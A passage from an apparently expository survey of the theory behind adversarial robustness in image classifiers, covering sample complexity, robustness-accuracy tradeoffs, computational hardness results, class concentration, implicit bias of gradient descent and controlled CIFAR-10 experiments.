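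This estimate extrapolates from at most 50,000 images and applies only to nearest neighbour. A network can correctly classify images far from any in its training set, as its clean accuracy shows. But the estimate does show that no feasible training set would cover the space of photographs densely enough for the separation between classes alone to make a classifier robust and accurate.

### Robust learning from noisy examples

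The exponential gap depends on an arbitrary table. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove a smaller gap for two classes that follow bell curves around the points θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. At an l-infinity radius ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, a number of examples of order

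$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

is enough for 99% robust accuracy, and no learner can manage with fewer than about this number divided by log d.

The extra data is needed because an adversary can exploit the noise in what the classifier has learned. Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get the weights w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x. With one training example, w·x has a mean of 10,000 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

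An adversary with a radius of 0.25 can shift w·x by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With one example, the weights are mostly noise and their absolute values add up to about 40,700, so the adversary can shift w·x by about 10,200, and robust accuracy falls to about 47%. With ten examples, much of the noise cancels out, the possible shift drops to about 3,800, and robust accuracy is close to 100%.

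The lower bound for every learner uses a different argument. The best estimate of θ after n examples is some vector z. If no coordinate of z is larger than ε, the adversary can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given the n examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The shift is the same for every learner and, apart from its sign, for every input.

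CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so √d is only about 55, and the factor ε² and the logarithm reduce the gap further. Even a full factor of 55 would only raise the number of images from 50,000 to 2.8 million, far fewer than 10³¹. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their distributions are much simpler than image datasets. Bell curves also overlap, so premise 1 is false for them.

Schmidt and colleagues give a second distribution in which each coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches a pattern for its class only slightly more than half the time. Learning a robust linear classifier again takes many more training examples than learning an ordinary one. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 first, as in Nakkiran's construction, undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one training example is then enough for 99% robust accuracy.

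This distribution does resemble one image dataset, MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a fixed layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of MNIST images that Schmidt and colleagues' networks needed to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images including its extra images, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

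### Linear classification of separated data

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study classes that do not overlap and that a linear boundary can separate even after perturbation. The amount of training data needed to learn a robust classifier depends on how much of the gap between the classes remains after perturbation.

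When the boundary lies exactly one perturbation radius from the edge of each class, any learner trained on n examples in d dimensions has an expected robust error of at least order d/n on some such distribution. On the same distributions, the max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the training points, has an expected clean error of order 1/n. Reaching a given robust error can therefore take on the order of d times as many examples as reaching the same clean error, a factor of 3,072 at CIFAR-10's dimension if the constants are ignored. The learner needs more examples because only one of the boundaries that accurately separate the classes is also fully robust, and finding its exact tilt requires examples at the very edge of each class.

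The factor disappears when the classes are further apart than the perturbations require. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a simple form of adversarial training:

1. Start with all weights at zero and take the training examples one at a time.
2. Move each example as far as the radius allows in the direction that most favours the wrong label.
3. If the current weights misclassify the moved example, multiply it by its label and add it to the weights.

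The expected robust error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{D}{\gamma}\right)^2,$$

where D is the l2 diameter of the data, including the balls around all inputs, and γ is the l2 distance that remains between those balls and the best flat boundary. The dimension d does not appear. If D were ten times γ, then, constants aside, 10,000 examples would bring the robust error to about 1% in any number of dimensions.

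This implies that robust learning takes little data and computation when the radius is far below the gap. But the gap here is the distance to a flat boundary, while Yang and colleagues measured distances between images, so the result may support the objection less than it seems to. The two distances can be very different. In the No Free Robustness tasks, inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart, but unless a flat boundary can separate the corners, every flat boundary that classifies the inputs correctly comes within δ of some of them. An adversary with a radius of δ then leaves γ at zero.

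No flat boundary in the space of pixel values separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that kernel classifiers, which draw a flat boundary after a fixed transformation of the inputs, can also be learned from little data, but the classes must be separated by a margin after the transformation. For photographs that margin is unknown, and the distances between CIFAR-10 images don't determine it.

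### Accuracy lost to adversarial training on a small sample

Adversarial training can also reduce clean accuracy simply because the sample is small. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear regression, which predicts a number, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They assume that the labels contain no noise and that perturbations never change the true answer, so the best linear predictor has zero clean error and zero robust error, consistent with the objection.

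Suppose the true rule in their three-dimensional example is x₁ + x₃, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. Many linear rules fit this input, and ordinary training picks the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, which is x₃. Now suppose the adversary may add c(1, 1, −1) for any c between −1 and 1, which never changes x₁ + x₃. One perturbed copy of the training input is then (1, 1, 0), also with the answer 1. To fit both inputs, the weights on x₁ and x₂ must add up to 1, and the smallest such weights are ½ and ½.

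The new rule no longer reacts to the adversary, but it puts weight on x₂, which has nothing to do with the answer. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow bell curves around zero with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the average squared errors are:

| Training | Rule learned | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | x₃ | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| With the perturbed copy | ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
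| With the perturbed copy and unlabelled inputs | 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ + x₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| True rule | x₁ + x₃ | 0 | 0 |

The perturbed copy carries a correct label, yet fitting it raises the clean error from 1.0 to 2.5. Raghunathan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the change:

$$\text{ordinary error}-\text{augmented error}=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v.$$

Here Σ describes how much the inputs vary in each direction, v is the part of the true weights learned from the perturbed copies, and w is the part still unknown. The first term is never negative, but the second can be negative and larger in size. In the example, v is (½, ½, 0) and w is (½, −½, 0), so the terms are 2.5 and −4, and the error rises by 1.5. Clean error cannot rise when the inputs vary equally in all directions, or when the training data and their perturbed copies together cover every direction.

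The third row of the table shows robust self-training, a method that others proposed and Raghunathan and colleagues analyse. An ordinary model first labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. A second model then trains robustly on these and the original data. In the example, the unlabelled inputs show that x₂ varies much more than x₁. A large weight on x₂ would move the predictions far from those of the ordinary model, so the method keeps that weight small. For linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the method's clean error never exceeds the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

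On CIFAR-10, self-training removed only part of the loss in clean accuracy. At a radius of 8/255, adversarial training alone gave 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under attack. Adding self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised these figures to 91.8% and 58.5%. Ordinary networks reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the extra images and 96.4% with them, so the loss fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the loss from adversarial training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows, so they suggest that it might vanish with unlimited data.

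The result shows that a loss of clean accuracy in trained models is not evidence against the existence of a classifier that is both robust and accurate. But it comes from linear regression in three dimensions, which does not resemble image classification, and it depends on how the learner chooses among rules that fit the data.

Unlabelled data help because part of robustness doesn't depend on labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, and a learner can reduce the stability part without labels. But it needs enough unlabelled inputs. In the No Free Robustness tasks, the last coordinate of every unlabelled input reveals its label, yet the learner would still have to see most of the four million corners.

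More data doesn't always steadily reduce the loss of clean accuracy from robust training, either. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that when the adversary is weak, this loss first grows with the number of training examples, then shrinks, and vanishes with unlimited data. When perturbations are large enough to change the true answer, the loss persists.

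With few examples, adversarial training can even lower robust accuracy. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) proves this for two classes that lie a distance r apart along one coordinate, with random noise in all the others. The adversary may change only the informative coordinate, by less than r/2, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. When there are fewer examples than noisy coordinates, robust error rises steadily with the radius used in training.

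Training on perturbed examples has the same effect here as moving the classes closer together. With a training radius of ε, the informative coordinate separates the training examples by only r − 2ε. In a small sample, the noise also happens to separate the two classes, so the max-margin classifier relies less on the informative coordinate and more on the noise.

In a case with 1,000 coordinates, 50 examples, r = 6 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, a radius of 0.6 gives a robustness ratio of 0.2. Clarysse and colleagues' formula for the learned weights implies that the robust error at that radius is about 5% after ordinary training and about 9% after adversarial training at the same radius.

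The assumed adversary concentrates on the one coordinate that carries the label, whereas the usual l-infinity adversary on images can change every pixel value slightly. Clarysse and colleagues compare the assumed attack to visible changes that hide the object, such as darkening or blurring a bird or masking part of a picture. They found the same effect for such changes on photographs of birds and on CIFAR-10, but only with small training sets. The effect therefore does not explain the results at the usual radii for classifiers trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

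### Enough data but too much computation

Even when there is enough data to learn a robust classifier, learning one may take more computation than is feasible. In their paper on computational constraints, Bubeck and colleagues prove that robust learning often needs relatively few examples if computing time is unlimited.

Suppose the learner knows that its task is one of N possible tasks, each with a perfectly robust classifier. It tests all N classifiers under attack on the training set and keeps one that makes no errors. A classifier with a robust error above 1% passes n tests with a probability below 0.99^n. The chance that any such classifier survives is therefore below N × 0.99^n, which is at most 1/3 when

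$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln N+\ln 3}{0.01}.$$

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of possible tasks. For 2^3,072 tasks, about 213,000 examples are enough. This is consistent with the No Free Robustness theorem, because the number of tables in that theorem's family is doubly exponential in the number of corner coordinates. With 22 corner coordinates, the formula gives about 290 million examples.

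Bubeck and colleagues argue that real data are more like the manageable case. If a neural network can generate a close approximation of each class, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the number of weights in the generator, not exponentially with the number of pixels. This assumption is among the more realistic ones, since such networks can produce convincing photographs. But the bound may far exceed the size of existing datasets. For a generator with 100 million weights, it would be hundreds of millions of images or more.

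Testing every candidate takes exponential time. Bubeck and colleagues therefore construct a task in which a polynomial number of examples is enough for robust learning, but no algorithm in a broad class can do it efficiently. A flat boundary still gives an efficient non-robust classifier. Each input begins as random noise in many dimensions. Within a hidden subspace of few dimensions, the two classes follow well-separated distributions, but many of their averages match those of plain noise. A learner that knew the subspace could classify robustly, but for one that doesn't, nearly everything it can easily measure looks the same for both classes.

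The proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which have access only to approximate averages over the distribution, not to individual examples. Most standard learning methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this description. Such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a robust classifier, even if the answers are exponentially precise. A robust classifier exists at any chosen l2 radius M, but these algorithms cannot efficiently learn one even for an arbitrarily small chosen radius ε. Wide separation therefore doesn't help here either, since M can be a thousand times ε.

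Nearest neighbour is not a statistical-query algorithm, but Bubeck and colleagues expect it to fail too, because distances to the two classes have nearly the same distribution. The hidden subspace was chosen to make learning hard. Nothing suggests that the classes of photographs are hidden in this way, and the parts of a photograph that show a cat are usually easy to find.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier for some tasks. It builds on the task with two secret primes by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues. The known efficient classifier for that task can correct only a constant number of flipped bits, because it tries every possible correction in turn. The 2019 paper's main construction tolerates changes to an eighth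 of all bits.

The proof combines a pseudorandom function with an error-correcting code. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. An error-correcting code stores a string with enough redundancy to recover it after some bits have changed. Unperturbed inputs also contain an easy clue to the label, which a learner can read without the key. Once the adversary erases that clue, the labels look random to the learner, but a classifier with the key can still repair the input and compute its label.

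The pseudorandom function plays the same role as the arbitrary table in the No Free Robustness theorem, but a short key describes it completely. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so by the formula above, about 18,000 examples are enough to identify a classifier with at most 1% robust error. Trying every key is infeasible, and the construction allows no efficient alternative if one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography depends on them.

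Another of their tasks relies on a stronger assumption, that it is hard to solve certain systems of equations when some of the answers are wrong. In this task, an efficient learner can generate new examples of both classes but cannot classify perturbed examples better than chance. So a learner that can generate realistic images of cats and dogs can't necessarily classify them robustly.

Degwekar and colleagues doubt that natural images produce such tasks. They prove that if a task had an efficient robust classifier but no efficient algorithm could learn one, the task would yield a one-way function. If the task also had certain natural properties, it would yield a weak form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. They would be very surprised if classifying photographs provided either, and they suggest, optimistically, that when a natural task has a robust classifier,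 an efficient algorithm can find it.

That reading goes further than the proof, which counts a task as hard only if a single efficient adversary reduces every efficient learner to chance. Known attacks do not make CIFAR-10 hard in this sense, since adversarially trained networks already do much better than chance against them. The proof leaves open an intermediate case, in which efficient learning can reach, say, 70% robust accuracy on photographs but not 95%.

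## Theories that assume more than distance between classes

Distance between classes does not guarantee that a robust network of practical size exists or that a learner can find one. Several theories therefore make further assumptions about how each class is arranged in the space of images. These theories explain more than distance alone does, but researchers have rarely checked whether photographs satisfy the assumptions.

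### Classes that occupy little volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal, in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, study classes that are concentrated, meaning that most of a class's probability lies in a region of small volume. They scale inputs with n coordinates to fit in a ball of radius 1 and consider l2 perturbations. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at radius ε, they prove that at least one class has a region S with

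$$\Pr(S)\ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\varepsilon},$$

where C is the volume of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. If the K classes are equally common, every class has such a region, with Kδ in place of δ and the largest class volume as C.

The proof removes a layer of thickness ε from the surface of the region that the classifier assigns to a class. The remaining inputs are exactly those that no allowed perturbation can push out of the region. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its surface. For example, shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.99 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about the volumes of combined shapes, gives a similar result for regions of any shape.

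This necessary condition is weaker than it looks. Pal and colleagues assume that all data lie at least ε from the edge of the ball, so that perturbed inputs stay inside it. This assumption alone confines the data to a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times that of the full ball, however the classes are distributed. The theorem improves on this bound only through C, which can be smaller than the volume of the full ball.

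Without that assumption, large classes can be robustly separable too. Suppose both classes consist of static, with the first pixel above 0.65 in one class and below 0.35 in the other. A classifier that checks this pixel has full robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.14 if perturbed images must keep their pixel values between 0 and 1. Yet each class fills 35% of the cube of possible images.

Small volume isn't sufficient either, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore define strong concentration, which resembles separation but allows exceptions. It requires each class to have a region that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, with at most γ of the class's probability lying within 2ε of the other classes' regions. They prove that some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier assigns each region and its surroundings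 to the corresponding class, after removing the parts too close to another class. If 2% of each class lies outside its region and 1% lies too close to the others, a robust accuracy of 97% is possible. The proof doesn't use the volume of the regions. When δ and γ are both zero, the condition is essentially the r-separation of Yang and colleagues.

Allowing exceptions makes a difference when a few inputs from different classes are close together. In one of the paper's examples, coordinates run from −1 to 1, and each class lies in a very thin sheet, one where the first coordinate is close to 0 and the other where the second is. The sheets cross, so the smallest distance between the classes is zero and premise 1 is false. But only about 10% of each class lies within 0.1 of the other sheet, so a robust accuracy of about 90% is possible at a radius of 0.05.

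Concentration in this sense differs from concentration of measure, which concerns how fast the probability of a set of inputs grows as the set expands. The two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have both properties. They have no volume and are well separated, so they are strongly concentrated in the first sense, but a classifier that is 99% accurate on the inner sphere is still easy to attack there. Small volume therefore doesn't protect a classifier that makes a few errors.

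Pal and colleagues have not measured the concentration of image classes either. They suggest that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are concentrated, on the grounds that people classify such images robustly and certified defences have had some success. They infer concentration from the existence of a robust classifier, so citing concentration as evidence that such a classifier exists would be circular.

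In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out that the regions in this theory are hard to find or estimate. They derive explicit conditions for classes that follow bell curves. For photographs, they apply the theory to the output of a pretrained encoder, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers describing its content. They fit a bell curve to each class's outputs and assign a new image to the class whose curve fits best. On CIFAR-10, they report 90.1% clean accuracy and certified robust accuracies of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% at l2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

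These robust accuracies depend on an estimate of the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, so they are not proved lower bounds. They also reveal little about how photographs are arranged in pixel space, because training produced at least part of the structure. The encoder had already been through adversarial training, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues trained it further to make its outputs follow bell curves. Their theorem allows for an imperfect fit, but keeping the loss in guaranteed accuracy below 10 points requires a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between distributions) below 0.02, which is hard to achieve in many dimensions.

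### Well-separated clusters and ordinary training

Even when a small robust network exists and data are plentiful, training may find a fragile one. Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training set, and the training algorithm tends to find some of them rather than others. This tendency is called implicit bias. A simple case based on *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) shows how it can cause fragility.

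Suppose the data form 100 tight clusters, 50 positive and 50 negative. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μ₁₀₀ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so any two are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. No classifier can be robust beyond half that distance, about 0.71. Both of the following networks classify every centre correctly.

The averaging network has two hidden units, one for each label. The positive unit adds up the input's components along the 50 positive centres, and the negative unit does the same for the negative centres. Each unit outputs its sum, or 0 if the sum is negative, and the network predicts the label whose unit has the larger output. For an input at a positive centre, the positive unit outputs 1 and the negative unit outputs 0.

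An adversary can subtract 0.01 along each positive centre and add 0.01 along each negative one. This perturbation has length √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. It lowers the positive sum from 1 to 0.5 and raises the negative sum from 0 to 0.5, so any larger step in the same direction changes the label. The same perturbation works for every positive cluster, and its reverse works for every negative one. In general, the averaging network fails at a radius of about 1/√K for K clusters, however large the distance between clusters is relative to that radius.

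The robust network has one hidden unit per cluster, which computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2\,\mu_k\cdot x-1)$$

and adds its output to the score of its cluster's label. At a cluster centre, that cluster's unit outputs 1 and every other unit receives −1 and outputs 0. A perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes each unit's input by less than 1, so the right unit stays on and the others stay off. This network therefore withstands perturbations almost five times as long as the one that defeats the averaging network.

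Ordinary training prefers the averaging network because it needs smaller weights. In these theories, training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights θ of a network with one hidden layer approach, up to scaling, a solution of the first-order conditions for

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example.}$$

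Here f is the network's score, whose sign gives the label. On the 100 centres, with each unit's weights scaled to minimize the objective, the averaging network has an objective value of 14 and the robust network has a value of 224. Maximizing the margin relative to the size of the weights is therefore very different from maximizing the distance between inputs and the decision boundary.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this happens when the training inputs themselves are nearly perpendicular. Every solution of the first-order conditions has this weakness, even if it isn't the minimum, and making the network wider doesn't help. However, for inputs with 3,072 coordinates, the theorem covers at most 1,024 training examples, even if they are exactly perpendicular. In experiments, the same perturbation still changed almost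 all labels when the training set was much larger than the number of coordinates.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to clustered data and to new inputs. They assume that the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular and that each label belongs to a constant fraction of the clusters. With k clusters and d coordinates, about k(ln d)² training examples are enough for the trained network to classify nearly all new inputs correctly. Yet one shared perturbation, whose length is of order 1/√k relative to that of the centres, changes nearly all its answers.

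The proof uses the fact that each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate it. Frei and colleagues show that all clusters have similar total weight in the trained network. The network's output near any input therefore depends on the directions of all clusters, and the effects of small steps along each direction add up. For the 100 clusters, even the best flat boundary comes within 0.1 of some centre, so the trained network is no more robust than that boundary, up to a constant factor.

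One hidden unit per cluster is enough for a robust network, and if the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour classifier is also accurate and robust. Network size, data and computation are therefore not the obstacle here. These results confirm that training can fail even when a robust and accurate classifier exists, fits in a network of reasonable size, and can be learned.

But the results concern ordinary training. They may explain why Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 0.00% accuracy under attack, but not why adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by ten points. In the example with 100 clusters, the robust network is also fully accurate, but the theorems don't show whether adversarial training would find it.

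The assumptions are also hard to meet for images the size of CIFAR-10's, which have 3,072 coordinates. At that size, the condition in Frei and colleagues' theorem allows at most 307 clusters, even if every cluster is a single point and the centres are exactly perpendicular. If each cluster's radius is about 1/55 of its centre's length, the limit is nine. With nine clusters, the averaging network would fail at a radius of 0.33, nearly half the greatest possible radius, so it would need many more clusters to be very fragile.

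Researchers have only partly checked whether real data are arranged as the theory assumes. Min and Vidal found that, once the average image is subtracted, MNIST images correlate strongly with images of the same digit and weakly or negatively with images of other digits. For photographs of objects from Caltech256, they found clusters in a pretrained network's output, not in the pixel values. This makes the theory more plausible for a network's final layers than for its response to small changes in pixels.

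### Changes to the activation and the labels

Min and Vidal propose changing the activation function. Their hidden unit outputs

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\lVert w\rVert^{p-1}},$$

where w is the unit's weight vector. With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU unit. With p = 3 it responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

Early in training, each centre pulls on a positive unit with a strength proportional to the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the cosines with two positive centres are 0.3 and 0.1. With p = 1, both centres pull equally, so the unit turns towards their average. With p = 3, the pulls are proportional to 0.09 and 0.01, so the unit turns mainly towards the closer centre. A network whose units are each aligned with one centre is robust up to a radius of nearly 0.71, the greatest possible.

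Min and Vidal prove this difference only for the early phase of training and only when the training inputs are exactly the centres. They conjecture that training ends at the two networks, and support this with simulations of 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions. They also trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish even MNIST digits from odd ones. Raising p made these networks more robust and slightly increased clean accuracy, although the units did not learn individual digits. Raising p also helped on features that a pretrained network had extracted from Caltech256 photographs.

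*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves the ReLU part of the conjecture in a slightly different setting, where the output weights are fixed and the other weights start close to zero. Gradient descent then reaches the averaging network after a finite number of steps. The proof requires the number of dimensions to be at least of order k¹⁰ for k clusters, which would be ten billion for ten clusters if the constant were 1.

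Li, Pan and colleagues also prove that more detailed labels can make the network robust without adversarial training. In the example with 100 clusters, the network would learn to predict which cluster an input belongs to, and its 100 outputs would be combined into a positive or negative answer. Gradient descent then aligns each hidden unit with one cluster, and the resulting classifier is robust up to a constant fraction of the distance between clusters. This result also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent. Li, Pan and colleagues construct another network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but still fails at a radius of order 1/√k.

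They tested the idea by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Networks trained on all ten labels distinguished the two groups more robustly than networks trained on only two, and the same was true for even and odd digits on MNIST. This supports the proposed mechanism, but ten labels are not enough for robustness on CIFAR-10, because Yang and colleagues' ordinary network was trained on all ten and still failed on every test image under attack. It is unknown whether labels for finer categories would bring networks much closer to robustness.

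Convergence results for adversarial training itself exist only in simpler settings. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies networks that receive labelled examples as part of their input and use them to classify a new one. It proves that gradient flow, when training a single layer against an l2 adversary, approaches the lowest possible robust error as data accumulate. The network turns the examples into a linear classifier, for which the worst perturbation has an exact formula. The training problem is also convex, so gradient flow can't get stuck at a poor solution. Training networks with ReLU units isn't a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't extend to the clusters above.

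### Adversarial training as the radius shrinks

Morris and colleagues leave out both the network and its training algorithm. They consider the classifier with the lowest robust error among all possible classifiers and ask how far its decision boundary moves from the Bayes-optimal one as the perturbation radius shrinks. Let A₀ be the region that the Bayes-optimal classifier labels positive, and A_ε the region that the most robust classifier labels positive at radius ε. The Hausdorff distance between them is the greatest distance from any point of one region to the nearest point of the other. Within any bounded part of the space, they prove that

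$$d_H(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\ \le\ \begin{cases} C\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ may have corners,}\\ C\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth.}\end{cases}$$

The result holds for any norm, although what counts as smooth depends on the norm. The paper also gives examples indicating that neither rate can be improved in general.

Their assumptions are nearly the opposite of premise 1. Let ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x) be the densities of positive and negative inputs at x, each multiplied by how common the class is. These densities must vary continuously, and at least one must be positive everywhere. They are therefore equal and positive along the Bayes-optimal boundary. The difference between them must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary. If there were a gap between the classes, the boundary could lie anywhere in it, and the theorem would not apply.

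For example, suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, with ρ₀ = ½ and ρ₁ = x. The Bayes-optimal boundary is at 0.5, where the densities are equal. At radius ε, the most robust boundary b satisfies

$$\rho_1(b+\varepsilon)=\rho_0(b-\varepsilon),$$

which gives b = 0.5 − ε. The boundary therefore moves by exactly the radius. At a radius of 0.1, the two classifiers compare as follows.

| Boundary | Clean error | Robust error |
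|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Bayes-optimal) | 37.5% | 48.0% |
| 0.4 (most robust) | 38.0% | 47.5% |

The trade-off is small. Clean error increases by ε²/2, so halving the radius cuts the increase to a quarter. The increase is small because the two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes-optimal boundary, so a small shift in the boundary changes the error very little.

The proof starts from the point where the robust classifier's positive region extends furthest beyond the Bayes-optimal one, at a distance D. Negative inputs are more common there, by a margin of at least order D. Relabelling a ball of radius r + ε around that point as negative would make the classifier correct under attack on all negative inputs within r of the point, but might make it wrong on positive inputs within r + 2ε. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r + 2ε has about 1 + 2dε/r times the volume of a ball of radius r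 when ε is small enough. If D were much larger than dε/r, relabelling would reduce the robust error, which is impossible because the classifier already has the lowest robust error. Near a corner, taking r = D/2 shows that D is at most of order √(dε). If the boundary is smooth, a version of the argument works with r fixed as D shrinks, which gives a bound of order dε.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is 0.999 for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 and hardly shrinks with the radius. The new exponents don't depend on the dimension d, but the constants do. For a smooth boundary, the constant is proportional to d in the cases worked out in the paper. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius, dε is about 95, while no two images are more than 1 apart in the l-infinity norm. So although this radius is far below the distance between images, the bound is uninformative unless the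 remaining constant is below about 0.01.

Their finite-data theorem assumes that both classes have positive density throughout a bounded region, so any image in it could belong to either class. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest robust error on n training examples. With high probability, that classifier's boundary satisfies the same bounds if n is at least of order ε^(−3d/2) when the boundary has corners, or slightly more than ε^(−2d) when it is smooth. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 10^7,000 examples in the first case and 10^9,000 in the second. Morris and colleagues expect that roughly ε^(−d) examples, which is still more than 10^4,600, should be enough for a smooth boundary, since that many would put a training example in every ball of radius ε.

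## Controlled experiments on why robust training loses accuracy

Robust training might reduce clean accuracy because networks are too small, generalize poorly, or have too little data, or because of how pixel values are distributed. Researchers have tested these possible causes by changing one part of the training or the task at a time.

### Network capacity

To test whether networks are too small to be both robust and accurate, Yang and colleagues trained them with access to the test images. A network that was too small would fail even on images it had trained on. They used a version of robust self-training that has no unlabelled images and minimizes a weighted sum of the losses on clean and perturbed images. The CIFAR-10 network classified 100.00% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% under attack at the usual radius. The figures were 100.00% and 99.90% for SVHN, and 99.99% and 99.98%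 for MNIST. Without access to the CIFAR-10 test images, the same architecture and method reached only 83.87% and 41.75%.

A network of practical size can therefore correctly classify almost every point an attack tests in the balls around 10,000 particular photographs. This doesn't show that it can do the same around new photographs, since some function robustly fits even the shuffled CIFAR-10 labels.

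Prach and Lampert did a similar test, but measured robustness with proofs instead of attacks. They trained networks whose layers limit the Lipschitz constant to at most 1 for 3,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, without the usual random crops and flips. A fully connected network reached almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images even at an l2 radius of 1, seven times the radius they mostly use. It did much worse on test images at every radius. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, although they expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

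Another of their results shows that fitting the training images robustly is weak evidence of accuracy on new images. When they reduced every image to 16 numbers, a Lipschitz network still fitted 97% of the training images robustly, but an ordinary network using the same reduced images classified only 43% of the test images correctly.

But smaller networks lose more clean accuracy. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture at three widths, with and without adversarial training at a radius of 8/255. The table's last two columns give accuracy under attack after adversarial training.

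| Relative width | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 78.4% | 50.4% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 90.3% | 43.2% |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 27.3 points in the narrowest network but by only 9.6 points in the widest, so limited capacity explains part of the loss in small networks. However, going from width 1 to width 4 raised accuracy under attack by 40 points on the training images and lowered it by 2 points on the test images. Three widths are too few to show whether the loss of clean accuracy would keep shrinking in still larger networks.

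Robust networks also have different architectures from ordinary ones, which might make them generalize worse. To test this, Prach and Lampert built one Lipschitz architecture and changed only the loss function. The loss divides the class scores by the scores' standard deviation plus a constant t. At t = 0, multiplying all scores by the same factor doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't reward large differences between scores. At t = 0.1, the network has to make the differences large in absolute terms, which guarantees robustness in a Lipschitz network.

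With t = 0, the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified robust accuracy. With t = 0.1, clean accuracy fell to 76.8% and certified robust accuracy rose to 61.7%. So the architecture can generalize well when robustness doesn't matter, but no value of t gave good results on both measures.

### Generalization to new images

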